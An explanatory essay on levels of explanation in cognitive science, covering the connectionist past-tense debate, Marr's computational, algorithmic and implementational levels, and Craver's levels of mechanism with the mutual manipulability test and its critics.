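# Levels of Mechanism and Levels of Analysis in Cognitive Explanation

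## What does it mean for one explanation to be at a higher level than another?

In cognitive science and the philosophy of mind, a level is a position in a ranking of explanations, or of the things they explain. An explanation of someone's choice in terms of goals and beliefs usually ranks above an explanation in terms of neurons. Scientists use such rankings to divide up their work, and sometimes to argue that two theories only seem to conflict because they describe the same mind at different levels. That argument works only if it is clear what "higher" means, and the word has several meanings.

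A 1980s dispute about how children learn the English past tense shows why the distinction between levels can matter. Children pass through roughly three stages. They begin with a handful of common verbs, mostly irregular, and get them right (*came*, *went*, *took*). Later they use many more verbs and add *-ed* to invented ones such as *rick*, but they also start making mistakes on words they used to get right, such as *comed* or *camed*. Eventually they use the correct irregular forms again and can still add the regular ending to new words. In the middle stage, it looks very much as if they are learning a rule.

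Rumelhart and McClelland, in *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* (1986), built a network to show that a system could behave this way without containing the rule. Its input units stand for sound features of a verb's root, and its output units stand for sound features of the past tense. Every input unit has an adjustable connection to every output unit, and the strengths of these connections, the weights, all start at zero. To produce a past tense, each output unit *i* sums the activity that reaches it:

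$$net_i = \sum_j a_j w_{ij}$$

Here $a_j$ is the activity of input unit *j* (0 or 1) and $w_{ij}$ is the weight from *j* to *i*. The further this sum rises above the unit's threshold, the more likely the unit is to switch on. The training procedure compares the output with the correct past tense, unit by unit. If a unit stayed off when it should have been on, the procedure slightly raises the weights from the active input units and lowers the unit's threshold. After the opposite error, it lowers those weights.

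The rule "add *-ed*" is not written anywhere in the network. Rumelhart and McClelland compare this to a honeycomb, whose regular shape comes from balls of wax pressing on one another. A rule can describe the shape, but the rule is not stored in the wax. In 1993 the Stanford University News Service reported that a network Rumelhart had trained only on examples made childlike errors such as *goed*.

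Critics answered that even a successful theory of this kind is only about something beneath psychology. The psychologist Donald Broadbent had already raised this objection in 1985 against a model of memory by the same two researchers. Rumelhart and McClelland (1985) report in *Levels Indeed! A Response to Broadbent* that he conceded that memory is probably distributed across many units, but held that this is a claim about physiology, to which psychological evidence is irrelevant. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued at length in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) that networks may well describe the neural machinery that carries out symbolic thought, in which case they do not compete with a theory of symbolic thought. Seidenberg and Plaut (2012), looking back on the past-tense debate after 25 years, found it unclear who had won.

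### The two architectures

A *classical architecture* is a cognitive system that operates on structured symbols using rules that depend on their structure. Fodor and Pylyshyn, who think the mind has such an architecture, illustrate it with a machine that writes P whenever an expression of the form P&Q appears on its tape. Given A&B, it writes A, and given (A or B or C)&(D or E or F), it writes (A or B or C), because the rule applies to any expression of the right form. The symbol A is literally a part of the symbol A&B, and this structure helps to cause what the machine does next. Fodor and Pylyshyn think the same is true of brains, where the structure of a thought has a physical counterpart that helps to cause behaviour.

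*Connectionism* is the modelling of cognition by networks of simple units joined by weighted connections. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* explains that the units are simplified analogues of neurons and the weights model the effects of synapses. This is probably a large part of why "lower-level" seems the natural word for these theories. In Fodor and Pylyshyn's connectionist counterpart to the tape machine, one node stands for A&B and another stands for A, and the network draws the same inference when activity in the A&B node excites the A node. But the A&B node does not contain the A node. Only its label has parts, and swapping the labels would not change how the network runs. Fodor and Pylyshyn take this lack of structure to be typical of connectionism. Chater and Oaksford's *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture* (1990) rejects that premise, since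 a number of researchers had tried to represent structure in networks.

### Three questions for any talk of levels

The philosopher Carl Craver, in *Levels* (2015), proposes three questions to ask whenever someone ranks things by level. What kinds of item are being ranked? What makes one item higher than another? What puts two items on the same level? The answers are easy for an American high school. The items are students, seniors are above juniors because they are a year further on, and two juniors are on the same level because both are in their third year. In the sciences, the answers vary with how the word "level" is used.

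| Sense of "level" | What it ranks | What makes an item higher | What puts two items on one level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Objects | Being larger | Falling in the same size range |
| Sciences | Fields, research programmes, disciplines | No single rule; the size and make-up of the things studied both matter | No precise rule |
| Processing | Processing units, such as brain regions | Coming later in the flow of information | Craver gives no rule |
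| Realization | Properties | Having a more concrete property that constitutes it | Craver gives no rule |
| Composition | Wholes and their parts | Having the other item as a part | Only a minimum condition: neither is part of the other |

The simplest way to order levels is by size. Puffins and porcupines are on roughly the same level, hydrogen and oxygen atoms share a much lower one, and everything in nature has a place somewhere. But the sciences don't line up with the sizes of what they study. Astrophysicists study far larger things than economists do, and it would be odd to put astrophysics above economics for that reason. Scientists can also study the same kind of object at different levels. Camillo Golgi stained cells to see their shape, while Alan Hodgkin measured the electrical activity of a squid's nerve cell, and they would have listed quite different parts of a cell as relevant.

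In levels of processing, "higher" means roughly "later". Visual information passes from the retina through the thalamus to the visual cortex, so the cortex is at a higher level than the retina. But the retina is not a part of the cortex, and a description of the retina is not a more detailed description of the cortex.

Craver asks what a ranking of levels sorts. Kersten, West and Brook point out in *Leveling the Field* that some researchers rank things in the world while others rank descriptions of them. Allen Newell, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, held that his levels were a property of nature. David Marr, a vision scientist, distinguished three levels of analysis, and Kersten and colleagues read him as ranking ways of describing an information-processing system. Craver treats Marr's levels as levels of realization, which would make them a ranking of properties. The two readings are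 probably closer than they sound. If an abstract and a concrete description are both true of one system, the system has both the abstract property and the concrete one, and we can ask whether the concrete property constitutes the abstract one.

### Realization and composition

*Realization* is the relation between a property or process and the more concrete one that constitutes it in the same system. In Craver's example of a bowl of soup in a microwave, the soup's temperature is nothing over and above the average kinetic energy of its molecules. The motion of the molecules therefore realizes the temperature rather than producing it as a further event, and the temperature cannot change unless something about the molecules changes too. An old cookbook apparently explained instead that the microwaves excite the molecules, which rub together and heat the soup by friction. This explanation wrongly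 treats the heat as an effect of the motion.

Realization is not causation, because on most accounts of causation a cause and its effect must be distinct, and the soup's temperature is not distinct from the motion that realizes it. Other kinds of level do allow causation between them. A five-millimetre louse can attach itself to a thirteen-metre whale, and activity in the retina causes activity in the cortex. Whether "lower-level events cause higher-level events" therefore depends on which kind of level is meant.

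*Composition* is the relation between a whole and the organized parts that make it up. An electric guitar, for example, consists of a body, a neck, strings, and pickups, which turn the strings' vibration into an electrical signal. A pickup is at a lower level than the guitar because it is one of the guitar's parts. It is not the guitar described more concretely, and it cannot do what the guitar does. Levels of mechanism are a stricter version of this relation because they include only the parts that contribute to the activity of the whole being explained.

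Composition and realization are easy to confuse because realization often involves parts too. A single water molecule is part of the soup, but it does not realize the soup's temperature, because its motion could stay the same while the rest of the soup cooled. The motion of all the molecules together realizes the temperature, and all the molecules together are the soup. Craver calls this micro-realization. Composition relates the soup to one of its molecules, while micro-realization relates a property of the soup to a more detailed property of the same soup.

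### Multiple realizability and autonomy

*Multiple realizability* is the possibility that one higher-level property or process is realized in different ways in different systems. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science uses the example of a shopper choosing a breakfast cereal. Suppose the shopper picks the option with the highest expected value, the average of its possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities. The shopper might calculate and compare the boxes' expected values, take the box with the best payoff on the most likely outcome, or imagine a few outcomes for each box and average their payoffs. Any of these procedures could in turn run on neurons or silicon.

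The three procedures in the example don't always agree. Suppose one cereal has a 60% chance of being worth 5 to the shopper and a 40% chance of being worth nothing, while another is certain to be worth 4. The expected values are 3 and 4, so a shopper who calculates them buys the second box. A shopper who considers only the most likely outcome compares 5 with 4 and buys the first, so this shortcut only approximates the function it is supposed to carry out. The encyclopedia lists as an open question how closely an algorithm has to match its function.

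*Autonomy* is the claim that a higher-level explanation can be complete, and can be tested, without facts about what realizes it. Suppose a supermarket manager predicts that sales of a cereal will drop if its price goes up. The manager can explain the drop by the shoppers' budgets and preferences, and check the prediction against the till receipts, without examining anyone's brain. If the explanation is also complete, it is autonomous.

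Multiple realizability gives autonomy some support. If shoppers with silicon brains would respond to the price in the same way, then the details of neurons can't be what makes the manager's explanation correct. But this support is limited, because the shopper with the shortcut departs from the highest expected value in a predictable set of cases, and one has to know about the shortcut to know which cases. One can accept that a process has many realizations and still think that the actual one explains where the higher-level account goes wrong. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science claims much less than full autonomy. It says that work at one level can often proceed, "at least initially", without a worked-out account of the others, and reports that philosophers who favour mechanistic explanation object to strict separation between the levels.

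### A clock and its gears

One explanation of how a pendulum clock keeps time can be at a lower level than another either because it describes parts of the clock or because it describes the clock more concretely.

One way to explain a pendulum clock is to describe one of its parts. The escape wheel, for example, has thirty teeth. The pendulum takes two seconds to swing out and back and lets one tooth past each time, so the wheel turns once a minute. This explains a lot about the clock, but the wheel is only one part of it and can't keep time by itself.

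Another answer is that a higher-level explanation describes the same whole system more abstractly. Described as a timekeeper, the clock shows the hours and minutes since noon or midnight. In more detail, it counts the swings of a regular oscillator and divides the count to move its hands. In still more detail, it is a train of brass wheels that slows the motion by a factor of 60 between the escape wheel and the minute hand, and by a factor of 12 between the minute hand and the hour hand. Each description is true of the entire clock. A quartz clock shares the more abstract descriptions, since it also keeps time by counting an oscillation and dividing, but it has no escape wheel. Its crystal typically vibrates 32,768 times a second, and a circuit halves that rate fifteen times to get one pulse per second.

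An explanation of a clock "in terms of gears" could be of either kind. It could describe one gear, which is a part of the clock, or all the gears as arranged with the pendulum and the hands, which together are the clock.

The same ambiguity affects the claim that a network theory is lower-level. It may mean that the units are parts of whatever produces the past tense, which is true but leaves open what the whole network is doing. Or it may mean that the network theory describes a symbolic system more concretely, as a description of a train of wheels describes a timekeeper more concretely. This would be true only if the network as a whole operated on structured symbols, but Rumelhart and McClelland offered their model as an alternative to an account on which the mind stores explicit rules. Fodor and Pylyshyn introduce levels mainly by size, from quarks and molecules up to rivers and galaxies,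 and then discuss whether networks *implement* a classical architecture. But a network is not smaller than the system it is supposed to implement, so implementation can't be a relation of size. Whether the network theory is "only" a lower-level theory, and most of what would follow if it were, therefore depends on whether "lower-level" means describing a system's parts or describing the whole system more concretely.

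## What do Marr's three levels of analysis distinguish?

David Marr's three levels of analysis are three ways of describing the same information-processing system. The computational level describes what the system computes and why, the algorithmic level describes the procedure it follows, and the implementational level describes the physical machinery that carries out the procedure. Craver counts Marr's levels as levels of realization because each description covers the whole system.

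Marr thought the vision science of his time was missing the top level. Neurophysiologists could describe what makes a cell fire but not what the firing was for. Computer vision researchers tested new methods of edge detection on pictures. Marr (1982) complains in *Vision* that nobody could prove which method was best, because nobody had worked out precisely what any of them should compute. He compares studying perception through neurons alone to studying bird flight through feathers alone, since the shape of a wing only makes sense to someone who knows some aerodynamics.

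### A cash register at three levels

| Level | Marr's questions, in brief | Answers for a cash register |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | What is the computation for, what makes it the right one, and by what logic can it succeed? | It adds, because that is how prices combine |
| Algorithmic | What represents the input and output, and which procedure turns one into the other? | Decimal digits, added from the right with carrying |
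| Implementational | How does a physical device carry out the procedure? | Mechanical parts, or wires and transistors |

The register computes addition, a function that takes a pair of numbers such as 3 and 4 to a single number, 7. This is true however the numbers are written. Marr then asks why a register should add prices rather than multiply them. His answer starts from rules that shoppers already accept. Buying nothing costs nothing. The total doesn't depend on the order of the goods, or on whether the shopper splits them into two piles and pays for each separately. Someone who buys an item and returns it has spent nothing overall. Marr claims that these rules define addition, so a machine that follows them has to add.

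Taken purely as algebra, the rules allow operations other than addition. For example, a register could charge the cube root of the sum of the cubed prices, and combine the totals of separate piles by the same formula. It would obey all the rules but charge about £1.26 for two £1 items. This machine is ruled out because a customer who pays for the two items separately hands over £2. The argument therefore depends on a fact about money as well as the algebra, which fits Marr's general view that the "why" comes from the world in which a device works.

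At the algorithmic level, a designer has more choices, starting with how to represent numbers. Thirty-seven is 37 in Arabic numerals, 100101 in binary and XXXVII in Roman numerals. With decimal digits, a register can add 27 and 15 by adding 7 and 5, writing 2 and carrying 1, then adding 2, 1 and the carried 1 to get 4, for a total of 42. In binary, it would have to carry whenever a column came to more than 1. The representation also affects which facts are easy to see. Powers of 10 are easy to recognize in decimal but powers of 2 are not, and the reverse is true in binary. Even after choosing a representation, the designer can usually choose between several algorithms, some faster and others less sensitive to small errors in the data.

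A child adding on paper and an electronic cash register may follow the same carrying procedure, in which case they differ only at the implementational level. Marr also gives the example of a computer made of Tinkertoys, a children's wooden construction set, which plays tic-tac-toe using a standard algorithm that never loses.

### Finding edges

The function of a cash register is familiar and the reasons for it are fairly obvious, but it takes some work to find out what vision does and why.

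An image on the retina is roughly an array of light intensities, *I*. To find where the intensity changes sharply, Marr's theory first blurs the image with a Gaussian filter, *G*, which replaces each point by a weighted average of the points around it and so removes very fine detail. It then takes the second derivative, written ∇², which measures how quickly the rate of change is itself changing:

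$$\nabla^2 G * I$$

The star means that the filter is applied at every point of the image. The last step is to mark the *zero-crossings*, where the result changes sign.

One can do this by hand, without the blurring, for a single row of intensities such as 10, 10, 10, 12, 18, 20, 20, 20. The differences between neighbours are 0, 0, 2, 6, 2, 0, 0. The differences between those differences are 0, 2, 4, −4, −2, 0. The sign changes between 4 and −4, where the intensity rises most steeply, from 12 to 18.

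So far this is only arithmetic on an array of numbers. Shagrir and Bechtel, in *Marr’s Computational Level and Delineating Phenomena*, highlight a passage in which Marr says we have no right to call zero-crossings edges until we say why. "Edge" suggests a physical boundary, such as the rim of a table. The name is justified because reflected light often changes sharply along such boundaries, so a system that finds sharp changes in the image will tend to find boundaries in the world. If light changed gradually at the rims of objects and sharply everywhere else, the same calculation would still produce zero-crossings, but they would be useless for finding tables. Even in our world the match is imperfect, because the border of a shadow also produces a sharp change.

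This is why the computational level has two parts. The formula specifies what is computed, and the fact about light and boundaries explains why. Neither specifies an algorithm, since blurring the image and then taking the second derivative gives the same result as doing both at once with a combined filter.

### The neural integrator

Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr’s Three Levels of Analysis*, apply the scheme to the control of eye movements. When the eyes jump to a new target, the brain has signals for how fast they should move. But the eye muscles also need a signal for the position in which to hold the eyes afterwards. A network in the brainstem called the *neural integrator* produces the position signal from the velocity signals. If *v* is the eye's velocity, its position *E* at time *t* is

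$$E(t) = E(0) + \int_0^t v(s)\,ds$$

If the velocity signal represents 200 degrees per second and lasts a twentieth of a second, its integral is 10 degrees. The integral stays there after the velocity signal stops, which gives the muscles a steady signal to hold the eyes in place.

The "what" here is integration. The "why" is that the position of a real eye is also the integral of its velocity. The network's output therefore matches where the eyes should be, which it would not do if the network multiplied or factorized its inputs. This correspondence also helped researchers discover the function. Recordings showed velocity signals entering the network and position signals leaving it, and researchers could infer from the relation between velocity and position that the network integrates.

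At the algorithmic level, the network keeps a running total. Egan explains in *Function-Theoretic Explanation and Neural Mechanisms* that it adds each new pulse of velocity to the previous sum, or subtracts it if the movement is in the opposite direction. The best evidence that the brain stores the result is that people can hold their eyes still for twenty seconds or more in complete darkness. For the implementation level, Egan describes a model by the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung, in which every unit is connected to every other. The network has a continuous line of stable states, one for each eye position. A pulse moves the network off this line, and it then settles at a new point on it. Only the state of the whole network, not any single unit, could represent the eye's position.

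### What does the computational level explain?

Marr gave computational theories of several visual tasks but no systematic account of what makes a theory computational. Philosophers have interpreted him quite differently, and they disagree most about whether the computational level explains anything.

Many interpreters take Marr's computational level to be a statement of the phenomenon that needs explaining. For edge detection, it would state that the visual system turns representations of light intensity into representations of edges, and explanation would start with the algorithm. Shagrir and Bechtel reply that this would make Marr's theories at this level trivial, because neuroscientists had found cells that respond to oriented lines well before he proposed them. This seems right, because saying that the system finds edges leaves out both second derivatives and the fact about light that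 makes them useful.

Others think that a computational theory describes an idealized competence, or what a system would do if nothing got in its way. A calculator with an eight-digit display can't show the sum of 99,999,999 and 1, but most people would still say that it adds and blame the display. On this view, the computational level explains what the system gets right, and the lower levels explain its limits and mistakes. Marr gives this interpretation some support when he calls Noam Chomsky's grammar a true computational theory because it specifies how an English sentence breaks down into parts, without specifying how a speaker works this out. The computer scientist Terry Winograd had objected that the grammar could not run on a computer, and Marr answers that finding an algorithm for it is a separate job. But Marr wants a computational theory to explain both what a system computes and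 why, and saying that a cash register is competent at addition doesn't explain why it should add.

Egan holds that the computational level specifies a mathematical function, and that this can be explanatory even when nobody knows how neurons compute it. Once researchers recognize a network as an integrator, they can understand its inputs and outputs through a function they already know, and predict outputs that nobody has recorded. Egan rejects the objection that this only describes the network's behaviour, as Kepler's laws describe the orbits of the planets. She argues that the network does integrate, and controls the eyes by doing so, whereas the planets do not compute Kepler's laws. Her argument depends on a real difference between computing a function and merely behaving in a way that fits it.

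Shagrir and Bechtel accept most of Egan's account of the "what" but think she plays down the "why". In their view, the computational level describes a fit between a function and an environment, and so explains why computing that function gets the task done. They illustrate this with depth perception. An object appears in slightly different places in the two eyes' images, and the visual system can use this difference, or disparity, to judge how far away the object is. First it has to work out which points in the two images match. If each eye sees four identical dots, there are 16 possible pairs and only 4 are correct.

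Marr and Tomaso Poggio proposed that the visual system matches dots so that each has at most one partner and disparity varies smoothly almost everywhere. This works because a point on a surface can only be in one place at a time, and because the surfaces of objects are mostly smooth. Shagrir and Bechtel imagine a world of spiky objects, where disparity would jump about almost everywhere. There would be no reason to expect a system that computed the same function there to pair the dots correctly. A description of the system's neurons could explain how it computes the function, but not why the function works in our world and fails in the spiky one.

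The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Egan agrees that taking the second derivative of an image would help an animal to see only in some environments, and that a full explanation of sight has to include the relevant facts. They mostly disagree about whether those facts belong to the computational level or supplement it. Shagrir and Bechtel's interpretation of Marr is probably the better one, since he calls the "why" the other half of the level. But Bechtel and Shagrir go further than Marr when they say that the visual system mirrors mathematical relations in the world. They acknowledge that he never discusses this explicitly and that the mirroring is always approximate.

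The choice between these interpretations affects how autonomous a computational theory can be. If the theory only states the task, it provides no higher-level explanation that could be autonomous. If it explains why a function suits an environment, it can do so without facts about neurons, but it leaves open how the system computes the function.

### Pylyshyn's and Newell's levels

Zenon Pylyshyn, Fodor's co-author, distinguished semantic, syntactic and physical levels. The semantic level explains behaviour by what a system's states represent. For example, a shopper leaves home at half past five because she wants milk and believes that the shop shuts at six. The syntactic level covers the symbols that encode this belief and desire, and the rules that operate on them according to their form. The physical level covers the neurons or circuits that realize the symbols.

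Allen Newell's knowledge level is close to Pylyshyn's semantic level. At the knowledge level, one predicts an agent's actions by assuming that it does what it knows will serve its goals. The symbol level, just below, is for describing programs and data structures, and several levels of hardware lie beneath it.

The top levels of Pylyshyn's and Newell's schemes don't match Marr's very well. According to Shagrir and Bechtel, both schemes merge Marr's computational and algorithmic levels and then add a new level above them. For example, nobody's beliefs or goals explain why the neural integrator integrates, so there is little to say about it at the knowledge level, yet Marr's "why" question has a clear answer. Conversely, we can predict when the shopper will leave the house from what she wants and believes, although nobody could write down the function that she computes.

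A classical architecture, with its rules for operating on structured symbols, belongs at Pylyshyn's syntactic level. In Marr's scheme, the claim that a system has such an architecture would mostly be about the algorithmic level, because it concerns the form of the system's representations and the procedures that transform them.

### How independent are the levels?

Marr's scheme originally had four levels. Marr (1976), in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, put a level of mechanisms, such as adders and memories, between the algorithm and the basic components, and described the four as "nearly independent". His example is the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal down into waves of different frequencies. Someone with fast digital memory and multipliers would compute it with the fast Fourier transform, a serial algorithm, while someone with a laser and photographic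 plates would use a parallel optical method. The equipment determines which algorithm makes sense, but both methods compute the same transform.

Marr anticipated the objection that hardware constrains the choice of algorithm. In *Vision*, he calls the levels "coupled, but only loosely", and explains why brains and computers suit different algorithms. Nerve fibres can grow individually and in three dimensions, so a brain has around 10,000 times as many connections as nerve cells. The conventional computers of his day had about as many connections as logic gates, which made it hard to do many things in parallel. Marr did not think this showed any deep difference in what brains and computers can do, since one can rewrite any parallel algorithm as a serial one.

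Marr and Poggio replaced their first algorithm for matching the two eyes' images, mainly because of experiments on human perception, but they kept the same computational theory. This is decent evidence that the algorithmic level can be revised independently of the computational level in practice, though it is only one case, reported by the people who built the theory.

The objection is stronger when applied to the computational level itself. Marr describes an equation, due to the computer scientist Berthold Horn, that relates the brightness of an image to the shape of the surfaces in it. The equation can be solved for shape if the lighting and reflectance are known. But if neurons can't easily solve such an equation, the visual system may compute something cruder, and a theorist who worked from the task alone would identify the wrong function. Marr allowed for something similar in language,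 suggesting that some of the odder restrictions in Chomsky's grammar might come from limits on the brain's ability to analyse sentences.

Bechtel and Shagrir contrast Marr with researchers who model thought as Bayesian inference, the updating of probabilities based on evidence. These researchers work out which function a system should compute and assume that the real system comes close to computing it. Marr wanted to identify the function that the system actually computes. When the hardware makes these two functions differ, researchers can only find candidates by studying the task and the environment. To choose between the candidates, they have to examine the system's mistakes or the neurons themselves.

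## What are levels of mechanism, and how are they found?

Levels of mechanism relate what a whole does to what its working parts do, whereas Marr's levels all describe a whole system. *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited* (Craver, Glennan and Povich, 2021) describes a *mechanism* as a collection of entities whose organized activities and interactions are responsible for some phenomenon.

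A mechanism is always a mechanism for something. On this view, a roundworm has no single mechanism, but there is a mechanism by which it backs away when something touches its head. Touch-sensitive neurons fire, and other neurons pass the signal on to motor neurons, which make the muscles move the worm backwards. The gut is also part of the worm, but it belongs to the mechanism for digestion and presumably not to this one.

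Craver therefore defines levels in terms of activities. Suppose a system *S* performs an activity, ψ-ing, and another item *X* performs an activity, φ-ing. X's φ-ing is at a lower level of mechanism than S's ψ-ing if and only if it is a relevant spatiotemporal part of S's ψ-ing. In the example, the worm (S) backs away (ψ-ing) and a touch neuron (X) fires (φ-ing). The firing is at a lower level than the retreat because the neuron is inside the worm, it fires during the retreat, and its firing contributes to the retreat.

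The word "relevant" is the most important part of this definition because it excludes parts that don't help explain the activity. If we divided a dog into four slices of equal length from nose to tail, each slice would be a spatial part of the dog, but the slices would be little use for explaining how it walks. Craver also considers a pool player called Eric. Eric is part of a championship team and his hair is part of Eric, yet it seems wrong to say that his hair is part of the team. We can resolve this puzzle by looking at activities. A muscle contraction contributes to Eric's shot and the shot contributes to the team's victory, so the contraction is a working part of the victory. His hair is not a working part because it doesn't contribute to the shot or the victory.

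A working part doesn't have to be an object with a clear boundary. A synapse, for example, consists of the end of one neuron, a patch of the next neuron and the gap between them. These count as one part because together they pass a signal from one neuron to the other.

### Organization

The mass of a sand pile is roughly the sum of the masses of its grains, and swapping two grains doesn't change it. Craver, following the philosopher William Wimsatt, calls a property like this an *aggregate*. A mechanism's behavior is not an aggregate, because it depends on how the parts are arranged in space and time and on how they affect one another. If the cells of a hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, were rearranged into a bust, they would weigh the same but would no longer process any information.

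The difference is one of degree. The current through a cell membrane channel is roughly the sum of the charges that individual ions carry, and the brain uses many such currents in processes that depend heavily on organization.

This gives a fairly modest sense in which a whole is more than the sum of its parts. Two toothpicks laid across each other can work as a lever, which neither can do alone. Some philosophers believe in a stronger kind of emergence, in which a whole has properties that its parts and their organization cannot explain even in principle. Craver points out that such properties would not be at a higher level of mechanism. If thoughts emerged from neurons in this way, neurons would not be working parts of thinking, and the levels of mechanism that run from molecules to cells to networks would not extend to the mind.

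### Why these levels are local

In 1958 the philosophers Paul Oppenheim and Hilary Putnam divided the world into six layers: elementary particles, atoms, molecules, cells, organisms and societies. In their scheme, any two things in the same layer are at the same level, wherever they are.

One thing is at a lower level of mechanism than another only if it is part of it and contributes to what it does. The hippocampus is bigger than a nephron, one of the small filtering units in a kidney, but the nephron is not part of the hippocampus and does not contribute to its activities, so the question of which is at a higher level has no answer. For the same reason, Craver rejects the general claim that cells are at a lower level than organs. A cell in the hippocampus is at a lower level than the hippocampal activities it contributes to, but it is not at a lower level than the kidney. It may not even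 be at a lower level than everything the hippocampus does, since it could contribute to some of its activities and not others.

"On the same level" therefore means very little here. The minimum condition for composition is that neither item is a part of the other, and Craver adds only that both must belong to the same mechanism. The philosopher Lindley Darden noticed that treating this as a full definition has an odd consequence. Suppose that the hippocampus and the visual cortex both contribute to finding a route, and that a certain synapse is a working part of the hippocampus. The visual cortex would then be on the same level as both the hippocampus and the synapse, although the synapse is at a lower level than the hippocampus. Craver accepts this because he thinks being on the same level has no significance in this context. So when people say that two theories are both "at the neural level",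 they are probably talking about size or fields of research.

### Spatial memory

Craver's main example is an animal learning its way around a maze. The top level is the animal's navigation. One level down, the hippocampus forms something like a map of places and directions. At the next level, connections between cells in the hippocampus strengthen through a process called *long-term potentiation*, or LTP. The level below that contains the NMDA receptors, proteins in the receiving cell's membrane that help start LTP.

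In outline, LTP begins when a rapid burst of signals arrives at a synapse and excites the receiving cell. This changes the cell's voltage, which allows its NMDA receptors to open, but only if the sending cell has also released the transmitter glutamate. Calcium then flows in and sets off a series of chemical changes. Afterwards, the same incoming signal has a larger effect on the cell. LTP could help to store a map because it strengthens connections between cells that are active at about the same time.

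Each step down follows only one part among many, so a diagram of the whole mechanism would branch at every level. The hippocampus works together with neighbouring regions, and LTP involves much more than NMDA receptors, including protein synthesis and changes in the shape of the receiving cell.

In 1996 Joe Tsien, Patricio Huerta and Susumu Tonegawa reported an experiment that connected the bottom of this hierarchy to the top. They bred mice that lacked a gene necessary for working NMDA receptors in the main cells of CA1, a region of the hippocampus. The mice grew up without obvious abnormalities, but the synapses in CA1 did not show LTP. The researchers then tested the mice in a water maze, a round pool of cloudy water with a platform hidden just under the surface. A mouse has to use landmarks around the room to learn where the platform is.

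The mice without the receptors were worse at this than normal mice. The researchers also removed the platform and recorded where the mice searched. A mouse that had learned nothing about the location would spend about 25% of its time in each quarter of the pool. Normal mice concentrated on the quarter where the platform had been, while the mutants did not. The mutants could still learn to swim to a platform they could see, so they were not simply bad swimmers or unable to learn.

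In 2012, however, David Bannerman and colleagues reported that mice lacking the receptors in the main cells of the upper part of CA1 and of a neighbouring region learned the standard water maze as well as normal mice did. They did worse when the pool contained two identical markers and they had to use the markers' locations to tell which one showed where the platform was. If that is right, the receptors may contribute less to storing a map than to using it to make a choice. "Spatial memory" might then be two phenomena, and the receptors could be a working part of only one.

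### Mutual manipulability

*Constitutive relevance* is what makes a part a working part, and researchers need some way to test for it. In 2007 Craver proposed the *mutual manipulability* test. To establish that X's φ-ing is relevant to S's ψ-ing, it is enough to show that:

- X is a part of S;
- some change to X's φ-ing changes S's ψ-ing;
- some change to S's ψ-ing changes X's φ-ing.

If changing the part does not affect the whole, and changing the whole does not affect the part, the part is irrelevant. If only one of these changes has an effect, the test is inconclusive.

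Deleting the NMDA receptor and watching a mouse swim is a bottom-up experiment, because the researchers change a part and observe the whole. They could also stimulate a part instead of removing it. Similarly, researchers delete components of an artificial neural network to see what it can no longer do. In a top-down experiment, such as most brain imaging, the experimenter sets a person or animal a task and records what the parts do. The mouse experiment therefore meets only half of Craver's test. To meet the other half, researchers would have to show that CA1's receptors open, or that its synapses change, while a normal mouse learns the maze.

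### Can anyone intervene on a whole?

Baumgartner and Gebharter (2016), in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, argue that the top-down half of the test is impossible to carry out, at least on the theory of causation that Craver uses. On that theory, developed by the philosopher James Woodward, X causes Y, roughly, if one can change Y by intervening on X without affecting Y by any other route. To find out whether a barometer causes storms, for example, one could push the needle down by hand. Lowering the air pressure would not test this, because it would affect both the needle and the weather.

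Their example is the mimosa, a plant that folds its leaves when something touches them. Cells at the base of the leaf release potassium ions, the water pressure in the cells drops, and their tissue collapses. To show that the release of potassium is a working part of the folding, mutual manipulability requires an intervention on the folding that changes the release of potassium. But anything that makes the leaf fold must also change some of the relevant parts of the leaf, because the leaf cannot fold while they all stay as they were.

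The change in the parts can't be an effect of the folding either, because Craver holds that wholes and their parts do not cause changes in one another. A touch must therefore affect the folding and the parts by separate routes, just as air pressure affects both the needle and the weather. So neither the touch nor anything else that makes the leaf fold is an intervention on the folding in Woodward's sense. Baumgartner and Gebharter conclude that nothing counts as a working part under the test.

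They reach this conclusion by reading mutual manipulability as a requirement for every working part. Craver and colleagues reply that it was meant only as a sufficient condition. Their reply seems to be right about what Craver wrote, but it doesn't help much, because a sufficient condition that nothing can satisfy can't be used to identify working parts.

One way out is to accept that constitution is a kind of two-way causation between wholes and parts, as the philosopher Bert Leuridan does. Another, along the lines Woodward has suggested, is to relax the definition of an intervention so that a touch can count as an intervention on the folding even though it also changes the leaf's parts. Baumgartner and Gebharter show that the folding and the release of potassium would then count as causes of each other, which Craver wanted to avoid. To fix this, they add the condition that it must be possible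 to change a cause strictly before its effect changes. The folding overlaps in time with the changes in the cells that make it up, so neither counts as causing the other.

Even then, an experiment in which a touch changes both the leaf and its cells does not show that the cells' activity makes up the folding. The folding and the changes in the cells might be separate effects of the touch. Such an experiment is called *fat-handed*, after a hand too clumsy to move one thing without moving another. Baumgartner and Gebharter suggest looking for further ways to make the leaf fold. If the two effects were separate, researchers should eventually find something that produces the folding alone. If everything that folds the leaf also affects the cells, the best explanation is that what happens in the cells is part of the folding. This evidence can never be conclusive, because the next experiment might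 find an exception.

### Matched experiments

Craver and colleagues take a different approach and deny that top-down experiments intervene on a whole at all. They treat the worm's retreat as a process with a beginning, $\psi_{in}$, and an end, $\psi_{out}$. The touch on the head is the beginning and the backward movement is the end. A working part is something that happens on the causal path from one to the other. Three kinds of experiment can test for this:

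| Experiment | What the researcher does | Result that supports relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Inhibiting a part | Touches the head while the neuron is silenced | The worm fails to retreat, or retreats differently |
| Stimulating a part | Makes the neuron fire directly | The worm retreats |
| Starting the process | Touches the head and records from the neuron | The neuron fires and the worm retreats |

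None of these experiments requires intervening on the retreat itself. In the last one, the researcher intervenes on the touch and observes two of its effects, the firing and the movement.

Craver and colleagues also require the activity to match across the experiments. Suppose a touch makes a neuron fire in oscillating bursts, and a researcher separately makes the worm turn by driving the neuron at a steady 80 impulses per second. One could call the neuron "active" in both experiments, but they would not show that the activity caused by the touch makes the worm turn. The amount of activity must match too. A touch makes the neuron fire faster, and an extreme firing rate can kill the neuron, but it does not follow that brushing the worm's head with a hair can kill the neuron.

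A part that passes all these tests lies causally between the beginning and the end of the process. Craver and colleagues think this is what constitutive relevance is, and that the experiments are evidence for it.

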